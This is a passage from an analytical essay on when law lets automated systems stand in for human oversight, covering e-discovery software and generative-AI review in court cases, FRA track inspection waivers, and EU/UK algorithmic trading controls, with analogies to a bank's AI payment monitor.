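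The UK adopted the same idea in the Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023. The Act went through Parliament under a special procedure for Law Commission bills, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations*. Under the Act, a reliable system must ensure that only one person, or one group acting together, can control the document at any time. A transfer must also end the previous holder's control. Once Marsh receives the electronic bill, the seller can no longer use it to claim the chairs or sell them to someone else.

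### What better technology can cure

The law required bills of lading to have a feature that ordinary files lacked, and engineers could build it. Better systems can similarly address some objections to electronic wills, such as obsolete software, altered files and rival versions, and the draft wills Bill borrows heavily from the approach of the 2023 Act. A utility can also partly fix the problem of late notices by measuring how many customers open its warnings and sending paper notices to the rest.

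Formalities can encourage caution without paper, but only if the person makes the decision herself. According to Burges Salmon (2023), the Law Commission did not regard paper as central to this function, though it doubted that making a video would impress the seriousness of a will on the testator. A website could make Marsh wait a week and confirm her choice twice. But if software chose her beneficiaries and signed for her, the delay would be pointless because she would not have thought about the decision.

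Marsh depends on her witnesses for protection. A camera may show her face but not the son sitting beside her laptop. A wider view would help, but a witness also has to judge whether she seems frightened, and may have to answer questions about it in court years later. The Commission was willing to let witnesses attend by video, but it still required two of them and did not propose that software could be one. A bank that wants to replace its reviewers with software is asking for a change that even the Commission's reform did not make.

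### Whether the exclusions are only habit

A sceptic might say that legislators keep the formalities they grew up with and look for functions afterwards. Parts of the record support this. The Commerce Department received no comments on family law. It defended the wills exclusion partly on the ground that most state laws and probate courts already rejected electronic wills, which is close to citing habit as a reason. Johnson found very little academic writing on the rationale for English will formalities.

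Several US states, British Columbia and the Australian state of Victoria already do without some of these rules and allow electronic wills. English law has also given up a physical requirement before. A deed must be "delivered", which once meant handing it over, but the Law Commission's *Electronic execution of documents* explains that the emphasis is now on what the deed's maker intended. Given that change, it is fair to ask why a witness must still be in the same room as the person signing.

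But reformers relaxed some rules and kept others in line with differences in risk, which habit does not explain. The 2003 review distinguished customers who had chosen electronic billing from those who had not. The 2020 order allowed witnesses to attend by video, but not people signing on someone else's behalf. A useful test for any exclusion is whether its defenders can name the harm they fear and the evidence that would change their minds. The Commission named both for electronic wills. The American review did much less for family law, where it relied largely on existing state practice.

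The rule on witnessing deeds is harder to classify. The Commission thought video witnessing was worth proposing, and most of the people it consulted wanted it, so neither habit nor a lost function fully explains the refusal to accept it. The remaining difficulty was whether the wording of the statute allowed it, which better video technology cannot resolve.

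## How courts accepted software in place of human document review

Doubts about a statute's wording kept the Law Commission from accepting video witnesses for deeds. American courts did not have this problem when lawyers began using software to search for evidence, because the rules of litigation required a search but did not specify who had to read the documents. Judges could accept the software by interpreting existing rules, without new legislation.

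In a civil lawsuit in the United States, each side can demand documents from the other that bear on the dispute. Lawyers call this discovery, or disclosure in England. The side holding the documents searches them and decides which ones match the request, even if some may lose it the case. It doesn't have to find every relevant document, because Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires judges to limit discovery if its burden or cost outweighs its likely benefit. English competition cases follow a similar principle. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen v Meta Platforms, Inc. and Others* (2025) calls for a "reasonable and proportionate search", and the relevant factors include the number of documents and the cost of retrieving them.

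Junior lawyers traditionally read documents one at a time, and email made this very expensive. In 2011, five women sued the public relations firm MSL and its parent company for sex discrimination. MSL had about three million emails to search, and at its own estimate of $5 a document, reading them all would have cost about $15 million.

### How technology-assisted review works

In technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, lawyers read a small part of a collection and software predicts how they would have labelled the rest. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, the first judicial opinion to approve the method, described MSL's procedure:

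1. Senior lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 emails as relevant or not. They also labelled emails that they found with keywords, including some 4,000 from keywords that the women suggested.
2. The software identified properties of the labelled emails and used them to score the others from 0 to 100 for likely relevance.
3. In each of seven rounds, the lawyers would read at least 500 more emails to check whether the software was still finding new relevant ones.
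4. The lawyers would then read a random sample of 2,399 emails that the software had discarded.

The last step is to estimate what the software missed. The measures that matter here are recall, the share of all relevant documents that a review finds, and precision, the share of the documents it selects that are relevant.

Suppose Elena Marsh and several hundred other customers sue the warehouse company, claiming that it knew about the damp. The company has 100,000 emails. Its software selects 12,000, and lawyers read those and find that 9,000 are relevant. The lawyers then read a random sample of 2,200 of the 88,000 emails the software discarded, and find that 25 are relevant. Each sampled email represents 40 discarded ones, so the software missed about 1,000 relevant emails.

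| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 9,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Discarded (estimated) | 1,000 | 87,000 | 88,000 |

Precision is 9,000 out of 12,000, or 75 per cent. Recall is about 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90 per cent, so the false negative rate is about 10 per cent. The recall and false negative figures are rough because the sample contained only 25 relevant emails. The number missed could plausibly be between 650 and 1,500, which would put recall between 86 and 93 per cent.

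Lawyers often quote the elusion rate instead, which is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Here it is just over 1 per cent. But when relevant documents are rare, a search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of them. If the software had found only 1,000 relevant emails and 3 per cent of the 88,000 discards were relevant, it would have missed 2,640, and recall would be 27 per cent.

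None of these figures measures how important the documents are. Peck noted that finding one highly relevant email among the documents the software had discarded might require retraining it, while finding several that added nothing to the case might not matter.

### Why Peck approved it

The women suing MSL accepted the software in principle but objected to how the firm planned to use it. MSL wanted to review and produce only the 40,000 emails that the software scored highest. Peck refused to set a cutoff before anyone had seen the results. He approved the rest of the procedure because the parties had agreed to use the software, there was a large volume of email, the alternatives were expensive, the method was better than those alternatives, and MSL was open about its process. The firm had promised to show the women every email its lawyers labelled, including the irrelevant ones, unless legal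 privilege protected it.

Peck judged the software superior by comparing it with how human reviewers actually perform. He called the belief that manual review is the "gold standard" a myth, and cited a 2010 paper by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot which reported that human reviewers agreed with one another only about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Keyword searches could be much worse. In a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, experienced lawyers and paralegals searched 40,000 documents about a train accident and thought they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20 per cent.

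Peck also relied on *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), which reanalysed data from a 2009 exercise at the Text Retrieval Conference. In that exercise, research teams tested search methods on a shared collection of documents. Two teams that used technology-assisted review scored higher on recall, precision and F1 than the conference's official human assessors could have scored by reading the whole collection. F1 combines recall and precision in a single measure (about 82 per cent in the warehouse example). On average, technology-assisted review required people to read only 1.9 per cent of the documents.

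These results do not show that software generally beats lawyers. The assessors never read the whole collection, so the figure for manual review is an estimate. The software results came from two successful teams, and may be better than an ordinary law firm would get with the same method. Grossman and Cormack themselves warned that not all technology-assisted reviews are "created equal". A different weakness of the 2010 paper is that it scored the software against an unreliable earlier human review. Both papers predate the large language models that lawyers now use for the same task.

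Peck did not need conclusive evidence, because the software only had to be better than the available alternatives at a reasonable cost. He also rejected the argument that the software had to satisfy the test for scientific evidence at trial. He reasoned that whether a court may admit an email depends on the email itself, not on how someone found it.

### From first approval to ordinary practice

Three years later Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A*, approved another procedure that the parties had agreed on. Citing the decisions since 2012, he wrote that it was now "black letter law" that courts would let a party use technology-assisted review on its own documents. Courts still had not settled how much of its training data a party had to reveal, as *Magistrate Judge Peck Addresses TAR, Provides Insight on Important Issues* (2015) notes. Peck did not have to decide that question because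 of the parties' agreement.

England followed when Matthews (2016) approved predictive coding in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*, a claim by companies against their directors. The parties had 17.6 million documents, or 3.1 million after removing duplicates, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Predictive coding in the disclosure process*. Matthews's main reason was the "enormous" expense of a manual search, as CloudNine's *Predictive Coding is Officially Approved in First English Case* (2016) reports. He also drew on *Da Silva Moore* and found no weighty factors against using the method. These parties had agreed to it too, but later that year another English court ordered it without such agreement.

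In *Hyles v. City of New York* (Peck, 2016), a city employee suing for discrimination wanted the city to use technology-assisted review, but the city preferred keyword searches. Judge Peck agreed with her that the software was generally cheaper and better, and described himself as a "judicial advocate" for it. But he refused to impose it, reasoning that the party that holds the documents is best placed to choose how to search them. He wrote that the law requires reasonable and proportional results, not perfection or the best tool. If she later showed that the city's search was deficient, the city might have to repeat it.

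Courts therefore did not make the older method unlawful when they accepted the software, though Peck thought refusing to use it might one day be unreasonable. He also quoted a Tax Court judge who had observed that courts do not tell parties whether a paralegal, a junior lawyer or a senior lawyer should read their paper documents. The Tax Court judge saw the choice between people and computers as the same kind of question. A court could not have reasoned this way if the rules had specified who must read the documents.

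### Generative AI as the reviewer

The older software learned from lawyers' labels, but generative AI tools can follow written instructions, called prompts, that describe what counts as relevant. LinkedIn used such a tool, Relativity aiR, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a competition lawsuit by its subscribers. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* explains that LinkedIn narrowed its files to 204,444 documents with 25 search strings. The tool then made the final relevance decision on each one, while people checked samples from each category.

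On 30 June 2026, Judge Laurel Beeler treated LinkedIn's generative AI tool as technology-assisted review and applied the ordinary discovery rules. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) describes this as the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. It is a weak precedent because the subscribers never challenged the tool's use and the order does not bind other courts. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) notes that Beeler neither endorsed AI nor subjected it to extra scrutiny. The order also does not show that the tool was accurate, since LinkedIn did not have to reveal the tool's error rates.

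Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, see a sharp change from the older method, in which software found documents and a lawyer then judged them. The change is sharp for the documents the software selected, but even in 2012 nobody was going to read most of MSL's discarded emails, so review of those was already almost entirely automated. LinkedIn extended this kind of review to the documents its tool selected.

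The English position is more cautious. In December 2025 the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI in a claim against Meta on behalf of an estimated 46.6 million Facebook users. According to Mills's *The Use of AI in Disclosure*, the Tribunal thought AI-intensive review was not "generally inappropriate" if people applied stringent tests and checks. The Tribunal acknowledged Meta's doubts about whether language models could cope with so large a case. But it observed that errors and inconsistencies become more likely as a human review team grows, so adding people was not an ideal solution either.

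### The lawyer still signs

Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer must sign each discovery response in their own name. By signing, the lawyer certifies, to the best of their knowledge after a "reasonable inquiry", that the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable.

The women suing MSL argued that its lawyers had to certify that the documents they handed over were complete and correct, and that predictive coding gave those lawyers unlawful "cover". Peck replied that the women had misread the rule, which applies that standard to a party's initial disclosures, such as the witnesses and exhibits it may use to support its own case, but not to its responses to an opponent's requests. He added that with more than three million emails, no lawyer could honestly certify completeness, whatever the search method.

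Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer's signature, but the inquiry behind it only has to be reasonable. Courts let software take over reading the documents without changing either requirement.

When software makes the final decisions, the lawyer's inquiry is mostly writing prompts, checking samples and keeping records of the tests. ComplexDiscovery warns that lawyers who cannot explain those choices will struggle to defend their certification. A lawyer who can change the prompts or order another sample has real control over what they sign for. A bank employee who signed for a monitor they could not test or adjust would be closer to the "liability sponge" that Crootof and colleagues describe.

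### An opponent who can object

A company that searches its own files has a motive to overlook damaging documents, and using software does not remove that motive. The company's lawyers still write the prompts or label the examples. But the other side has an equally strong motive to find what is missing, and often has some way to do it. For example, Marsh may have kept an email in which the warehouse manager admits to a leak. If the company fails to produce its own copy, she can show the judge exactly which document is missing.

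*Federal Trade Commission v. Uber* is an example of such a challenge. Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and said it was a quarter of the way through, which implied a total of 72,000. The commission considered that total "shockingly low", while Uber expected about 156,000 once it included workplace chat messages from Slack. Uber's reviewers were marking only about 10 per cent of documents as relevant. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 training documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant. If the labels were wrong, he could order Uber to retrain the software. He refused to raise the recall target from 75 to 85 per cent because Uber's deadline was only 11 days away.

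Opponents can also negotiate checks in advance. In *James v. Cerebras*, the parties agreed to disclose every prompt and to report any change within three business days. They would also sample the discarded documents and expected an elusion rate of no more than 3 per cent, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). As the warehouse example shows, that limit alone would not guarantee good recall. Disclosing prompts is less common, since lawyers may regard them as confidential work product, and Berman and colleagues consider it unsettled whether courts will require disclosure.

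The opponent's power to check is seriously limited. The subscribers in *Schulte* asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates and error rates, but Beeler refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced, and she did not accept the number of documents under review as evidence of one. Only LinkedIn had the data needed to measure elusion. If Marsh had not kept the manager's email, she might never learn that it existed, and under this approach she would have little basis to demand figures that might reveal the omission. Ten days later, however, a federal judge in Washington sided with the party requesting documents in disputes over transparency and validation, according to eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs* (2026).

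The bank's second AI system would not face even this imperfect check. A customer may complain about a blocked payment, but she cannot inspect a sample of the monitor's decisions or ask a judge to order a new search. If the monitor wrongly lets a fraudulent payment through, the victim may not know that it examined the payment. The monitor's errors are also harder to measure. A lawsuit usually involves a collection of existing documents, so a random sample can represent the whole collection, and lawyers can often search it again. But fraudsters change their methods, so a sample of last month's payments may be a poor guide to next month's, and the money may be gone before anyone finds the mistake.

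A regulator could take over part of the opponent's role. It could draw its own random sample of payments the monitor had cleared, much as the commission obtained Uber's 300 documents, without first having to prove that something was wrong.

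## How automated track inspection replaced part of human inspection on US railways

American courts could accept document-review software because no rule specified who had to read the documents. Federal track safety rules, however, require a qualified person to inspect most main lines at least twice a week, on foot or from a slow-moving vehicle. In December 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, allowed railroads to drop one of the two weekly inspections if they measure the track by machine at least once a month (FRA, 2025).

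Track inspection machines compare physical measurements with published limits, which is easier than judging whether a bank's AI agent was right to block a payment. But the railroads faced the same legal obstacle as the bank, a rule that requires a person to do the monitoring, and their regulator stated what it wanted in return for relaxing the rule.

### What inspectors and machines look for

A track geometry measurement system uses lasers on a rail car or locomotive to measure the shape of the track as the train moves. It checks the distance between the rails (gauge), whether they bend sideways (alignment) or dip (profile), how much higher one rail is than the other (crosslevel), and how quickly that difference changes along the track (warp). It also calculates a speed limit for each curve.

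Whether a measurement counts as a defect depends on how fast trains may go. The FRA sorts track into classes, and a higher class allows faster trains but requires more exact geometry. A dip that is legal on a 25 mph freight line may be a defect on a 60 mph one.

The machines cannot directly detect problems with drainage, vegetation, crossties (the beams under the rails), joint bars (the plates that connect two lengths of rail), or switches and crossings. The FRA listed these limits when it refused a waiver in 2023, as Judge Smith recounts in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2024). A track inspector quoted in a partisan source, *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026), said the machines also cannot identify why the track geometry is getting worse, or stop to repair a defect before the next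 train arrives.

Unions often express this limit as a percentage. TTD's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), a policy statement from a federation of transport unions, lists 23 types of defect that railroads must look for. The machines can detect six of them, or 26 per cent. The track workers' union, BMWED, concludes from this that machines can detect only 26 per cent of all track-related defects, which does not follow. If a line had ten defects and all were geometry faults, a machine might find all ten. The count of types also does not show which defects cause the most derailments.

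### From test programmes to a court order

Railroads have replaced some human inspections with measurements before. The Long Island Rail Road, a commuter line, has a waiver from the 1970s under which it inspects track visually once a week and runs a staffed measuring car over it every quarter. Freight railroads wanted a similar arrangement, but with equipment that needs no crew.

In 2018 the FRA approved test programmes at the largest freight railroads. BNSF's covered 1,348 miles in rural Nebraska and Wyoming, according to Judge James Graves, who dissented in part from Smith's opinion. BNSF then asked to extend the arrangement to its whole network. The FRA declined because weather, geography and operations differed too much across the network, but in January 2021 it gave BNSF a five-year waiver for another 4,635 miles between Chicago and Los Angeles. BNSF could ask for more territory if that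 went well.

Five months later, BNSF asked for 4,717 more miles, mostly between Chicago and Seattle. The FRA refused in 2022, saying that an advisory committee was already working on national recommendations. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit found that the agency had not explained what the committee's work had to do with safety or the public interest, and gave it 100 days to decide again.

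The FRA refused again, saying that it still preferred to wait for the committee, that BNSF had not shown that a larger waiver would improve safety, and that BNSF's use of its existing waiver did not justify a larger one. The committee's working group met 11 times but could not agree, and the FRA closed the task in March 2024. That June the court rejected all three reasons and ordered the FRA to expand the waiver.

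In BNSF's test, the rate of geometry defects fell by 63 per cent on the line between Chicago and Los Angeles, according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*. Crawford (2022), a congressional letter to the FRA, quotes Norfolk Southern as reporting that machines rather than inspectors found almost all the geometry defects in its test.

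These figures are good evidence for using the machines but weak evidence for reducing human inspections. Several railroads never went below the legal minimum of visual inspections during their tests, and Judge Graves noted that BNSF had not cut its inspections as far as its waiver allowed. The improvement may have come entirely from measuring the track more often, which railroads could do without permission.

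### "Consistent with" safety

Congress allows the FRA to waive its safety rules if a waiver is "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety". The FRA applied a stricter test when it asked BNSF to show that a larger waiver would improve safety. Smith held that this error alone made the FRA's second reason unlawful.

The wording mattered because very few waivers could succeed if they had to improve safety. Since railroads may run the machines as often as they like, the choice was between machines with the full number of human inspections and machines with fewer. The machines' benefits are the same in both cases, and only the number of human inspections differs. Reducing that number could improve safety only indirectly, for example if inspectors used the time saved to inspect switches, or suffered fewer injuries because they were on the track less.

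Suppose that trains on a line would run over ten dangerous defects a year whether inspectors came once or twice a week. A waiver allowing one weekly inspection instead of two would not improve safety, but it should count as consistent with safety. If the number of defects rose to eleven, the answer would be less clear, and the court did not say how much safety a railroad may give up before a waiver stops being "consistent" with it.

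The court faulted the FRA for citing drainage, crossties and switches in 2023 without explaining why it had dismissed the same concerns when it granted the 2021 waiver. It did not find that machines were as good as inspectors. The FRA had also written in 2021 that its conditions, "if met, will allow BNSF to expand". The court read this as a promise and held the agency to it because it considered BNSF's use of the waiver a success.

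Judge Graves agreed that the refusal was unlawful, but read the 2021 conditions as permission to apply again, with no guarantee of success. He would have let the FRA reconsider questions such as the weather on the northern route. His reading seems to me a more natural description of how agencies test new technology, but the majority's reading is binding.

 A regulator that lets a company test a substitute should therefore be careful about what it promises if the test succeeds.

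### What the railroads asked for and what they got

In April 2025 the railroads' trade association asked for a waiver covering the whole industry. The FRA granted a smaller one that December and opened it to any railroad.

| | Railroads' request | FRA's waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Inspector travels over each main track | Once a month | Every two weeks, as before |
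| Machine inspections | Monthly | Monthly |
| Response to a geometry defect | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Response to a serious geometry defect | Within 48 hours | Immediately |
| Return to full human inspection | After two months over the limits | From the next inspection week |

The FRA chose weekly visual inspections because most of the test programmes had used that frequency. It will consider reducing the frequency further after the first year. The waiver lasts until December 2030, but the agency can pause it even for a railroad that has met every condition, for example if the track keeps causing derailments.

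A trained person must still review all the data the machines collect, and every reading outside the limits counts as a defect unless that person judges it to be an error. The railroad must then protect trains from the defect, for example by lowering the speed limit, and someone must measure it on site. This handling of alerts resembles AI-assisted oversight.

The 24 hours begin only when the reviewer has validated the data. The FRA requires railroads to validate it "promptly" but sets no deadline. If a reviewer takes three days to validate a reading and the railroad lowers the speed limit a day later, trains will have run over the defect at full speed for four days. The railroad would have met the 24-hour limit, though the FRA could still object to the delay.

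The FRA can also run its own measuring vehicles over the same track and compare the results. It could grant this waiver only because a regulation required the twice-weekly inspections and Congress had authorized the agency to waive its regulations. If a statute required the bank's analysts to review payments and let no one waive the requirement, a regulator could not excuse the bank, however good its software was.

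### When the human duty returns

Under the waiver's reversion condition, railroads must have no more than 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, and no more than 0.1 serious ones. A geometry defect is a spot on the track that would be legal only in a lower speed class. It is serious if the track would have to drop by two or more classes.

Suppose a railroad tests 1,000 miles of track and finds 20 defects, one of them serious. Both defect rates are exactly at their limits, so it passes. If two of the 20 defects were serious, the serious defect rate would be 0.2 per 100 miles, twice the limit. The railroad must calculate the rates by Saturday, and from Sunday it would have to inspect the track visually twice a week again until both rates were back within the limits.

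The railroads wanted the waiver to end only after they had missed the limits for two months in a row. The FRA replied that this condition did not adequately address the risk of derailment.

Each group of lines passes or fails as a whole, so how strict the limits are in practice depends on how a railroad groups its lines. A railroad with five groups can lose the waiver on one and keep it on the other four. CSX put all 4,516 miles of its waiver track into a single group, according to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026). In April 2026, before CSX began using the waiver, its machines tested 26,730 miles and found 60 geometry defects and one serious defect. The limits would have allowed 534 defects, including 26 serious ones, and all 26 could have been on the same stretch of line.

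Frequent testing also makes the limits easier to meet. If a railroad measures the same 1,000 miles six times, it has tested 6,000 miles, but a defect it repairs after the first run counts only once. This rewards railroads for measuring often and repairing quickly, which the FRA presumably wants, but it also means a low defect rate does not necessarily indicate better track.

A more serious weakness is that the rates measure the condition of the track, not the accuracy of the machine. A faulty sensor that detected nothing would produce a perfect score. Sending someone to measure each reported defect exposes false alarms but not missed defects. FRA measuring vehicles and human inspectors could find missed defects, but their findings don't affect the two rates that determine when the human duty is automatically restored.

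The rates also cover only geometry defects, although the waiver halves the inspections that find all other defects. If rotten crossties became more common because inspectors visited less often, both rates could stay low. Railroads must report every derailment on waiver track within 24 hours, but those reports would give the FRA some evidence of the problem only after a train had derailed.

The FRA anticipated that a railroad could cheat by lowering the speed limit just before a machine inspection. Slower track has looser geometry limits, so the railroad would record fewer defects and could then raise the limit again without repairing anything. The FRA treats this as data manipulation. It encourages railroads to slow trains near a suspected defect, but they must fix the track before lifting the restriction and be able to produce a record of the work.

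### The dispute over fewer visits

The railroads argue that the waiver will lead to earlier repairs, fewer injuries to inspectors and more efficient operations. Norfolk Southern (2025) told the FRA that it expected significant safety benefits from combining measurement with fewer visual inspections than the rules required. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that supports the waiver, reports in *Automated Track Inspection Goes National* that in some pilots machines found more than ten times as many defects as visual inspections did.

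The FRA treated the three promised benefits as claims that still needed data. Railroads may voluntarily propose ways to measure them and report the results each month, but CSX chose not to.

The unions do not object to automated inspection, and BMWED wants railroads to use it more often while keeping two human inspections a week. Railroads could already use automated inspection alongside visual inspection, and needed a waiver only to carry out fewer visual inspections. The transport secretary nevertheless presented the waiver as a chance to "complement visual track inspections" in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025).

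An inspector checks many things on each visit, so a railroad that drops a visit because a machine measures track geometry also loses a check on the joints, ties and drainage. Suppose a joint bar cracks at a random moment and an inspector notices the crack on the next visit. With two evenly spaced visits a week, the crack goes unnoticed for 1.75 days on average and 3.5 days at most. With one visit a week, it goes unnoticed for 3.5 days on average and 7 days at most. The monthly machine inspection does not shorten the delay because it cannot detect the crack.

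The same problem would arise if the bank halved the number of cases its analysts read because its monitor was excellent at spotting wrongly blocked payments. The analysts would then have half as many chances to notice anything the monitor was not designed to find, such as a customer being coerced.

The railroads' best answer is that inspectors can use the time saved to look more carefully at switches and joints. Closer inspection could outweigh the longer gaps between visits, but the waiver does not require railroads to use the time that way.

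### The first results

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF followed on part of its network a week later. CSX started in July and Norfolk Southern in August. BMWED estimated that the waiver would cover nearly a third of the largest railroads' track by July.

BMWED has published defect counts from the railroads' filings:

| | Found by inspectors | Found by machines |
|---|---|---|
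| Union Pacific, first month | About 610 | 90 |
| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | 157 |
| CSX, April, before the waiver | 252 | 60 |

The union treats these figures as evidence against reducing human inspections. Inspectors did find many defects that the machines did not, but these included defects such as rotten ties, which geometry machines are not designed to detect. The figures also do not measure whether defects stayed on the track longer, or caused more accidents, when inspectors checked it only once a week.

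Comparing geometry defects alone is more informative, and the results are mixed. CSX's inspectors recorded no geometry defects over 56,989 miles of visual inspection, while the machines flagged 60 over less than half that distance. Staff sent to verify these could not find about a third of them, which leaves roughly 40 real defects. At CSX, then, the machines were clearly better at finding geometry defects, despite many false alerts.

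BNSF's initial filing is less favourable to the machines. The machines reported 719 geometry defects and inspectors reported only 156, but inspectors found at least 42 serious defects and the machines found 10. This does not prove that the machines missed serious defects, because inspectors passed over the track more often and may have found some of them in places the machines did not cover. The result is still awkward for the railroads, because finding serious geometry defects is supposed to be the machines' main strength.

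BMWED also complains that the railroads have not released the underlying measurements, so outsiders cannot check whether a defect was already detectable when a machine passed. Union Pacific and BNSF had gaps in their machine coverage during the first months. The FRA has promised to publish the monthly reports with its own analysis, which should be more useful than the figures either side has selected.

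Four trains derailed near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect there. But Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the railroad said it had not reduced human inspections in the region. If so, those two derailments are not evidence about the effect of fewer inspections. Likewise, the FRA said that favourable data from a railroad that keeps all its visual inspections cannot show that reducing them is safe.

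### The attempt to forbid partial substitutes

In May 2026 Representative Dina Titus, a Democrat, proposed making human inspection a statutory requirement. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) used the text of a bill called the Secure Tracks Act. A qualified inspector would have to examine main track in Class 3 or above at least twice a week, with at least one day between inspections. Railroads would also have to run measuring machines at set intervals, such as four times a year on Class 5 track, which is less often than the waiver's monthly minimum.

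The amendment would also forbid the government to waive a rail safety regulation if the proposed alternative "fails to identify or detect all defect conditions" that FRA regulations recognise as unsafe. This seems to refer to types of defect, since no method catches every individual defect. On that reading, human inspection would pass because an inspector can look for all 23 types, but a geometry machine would fail even if it detected every defect of the six types it covers. The ban would also apply to rail safety regulations that don't concern track.

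A railroad might argue that its alternative combines a monthly machine run with a weekly human visit, and that together they cover every type of defect. That argument would fail on the faster lines, where a separate rule requires two visits a week. The FRA can waive its own regulations, but Congress would have to give it the power to waive a duty in the statute itself.

Unlike the FRA's two rates, this approach protects functions that a substitute would neglect. But regardless of the evidence from the waiver, it also rules out an exchange that might make the railway safer overall, such as fewer general visits in return for much better detection of geometry defects and longer inspections of switches.

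The House transportation committee adopted the amendment by 35 votes to 31, with 31 Democrats and four Republicans in favor, according to BMWED (2026). The amendment became part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport bill that the committee approved by 62 votes to 2 (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026). The Association of American Railroads (2026) objected that the bill contained "extraneous mandates under the veil of safety".

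The full House has not voted on the bill. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely in the few working days left before the new Congress begins in January. The waiver therefore remains in force, and supporters of the amendment will probably have to start again, possibly in 2027. Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to chair the committee, wants to use the bill as the starting point for negotiations that year.

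## Why trading rules require both automated and human monitoring

American railroads asked to replace some of their inspectors' visits with machines. Stock market regulators instead require firms that trade by algorithm to have automated controls, which the firms cannot replace with people. In Europe, regulators also require people to monitor the trading in real time.

A trading algorithm is software that decides when to send orders to an exchange, at what price and in what size. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That is nearly 1,500 trades a second. A person who spent ten seconds checking each one would have needed more than five years of full-time work. About 15,000 people working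 at once could have kept up, but checking would have delayed each order by ten seconds, and the price might have changed by then.

### Limits that act before anyone can look

The EU's rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which the UK kept in its own law after Brexit. The British regulator's handbook copy, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), lists the chapter on trading controls as last updated on 23 October 2025.

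Article 15 of the UK version requires controls that act before an order reaches the exchange. Software must block orders at prices outside set limits, orders of unusual value or size, and excessive numbers of messages. A firm must also cap how often a strategy can repeat itself. When the strategy reaches the cap, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm may send an order that the software has blocked only in exceptional cases and for a specific trade, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

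For individual orders, this is very close to AI-run oversight, although the software can be much simpler than AI. People set the limits beforehand and decide on exceptions afterwards. The arrangement works because the software, like a track-measuring machine, only has to compare a number with a limit.

The American counterpart is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. As the SEC described it in 2013, a broker needs controls "reasonably designed" to prevent orders that would take the broker or a customer past a pre-set credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The rule leaves more of the design to the broker than the European text, which lists particular controls. Even so, the SEC found Knight in breach partly because its main monitoring tool could show positions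 but not stop orders, so having an attentive person watch the screen would not have satisfied that part of the rule.

### People who must be on duty

Article 16 of the European regulation requires firms to monitor algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff who do not answer to that trader, and can challenge them, must do this. Software must alert them within five seconds of a relevant event. They must respond in good time and take remedial action where necessary, and regulators and exchanges must be able to reach them at all times. The terms "trader" and "staff members" plainly mean people, although the article does not use the phrase "natural persons", which the EU AI Act uses when it assigns oversight. A second algorithm could therefore generate the alerts, but it could not fulfil the duty to respond.

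At Knight's average pace, about 7,400 trades would have gone through in the five seconds before the alert appeared, and another 178,000 if someone then took two minutes to understand it. The automatic limits therefore have to act before a person does.

| Control | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits (Article 15) | Blocks the order | Set the limits, authorise exceptions |
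| Cap on repetition (Article 15) | Disables the system | Decide whether to restart it |
| Real-time monitoring (Article 16) | Sends an alert within five seconds | Investigate and respond |
| Kill function (Article 12) | Cancels orders | Decide to use it in an emergency |
| Manipulation surveillance (Article 13) | Flags suspicious trading, usually by the next morning | Assess it and report it |

The kill function lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It cannot undo completed trades, so it becomes less useful the longer someone hesitates. Compliance staff must always be able to contact whoever can use it.

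Article 13 requires firms to have an automated system that searches all their orders for signs of market manipulation. This is an unusual identity requirement because only a machine can meet it, and a team of expert analysts would not count. Firms must review the system at least once a year, including how well it limits false positives and false negatives, but the regulation sets no maximum for either rate. People still decide what to do about an alert. Monitoring staff refer trading that may break the rules to the compliance function, which assesses it and, where appropriate, reports it to the authorities.

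### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

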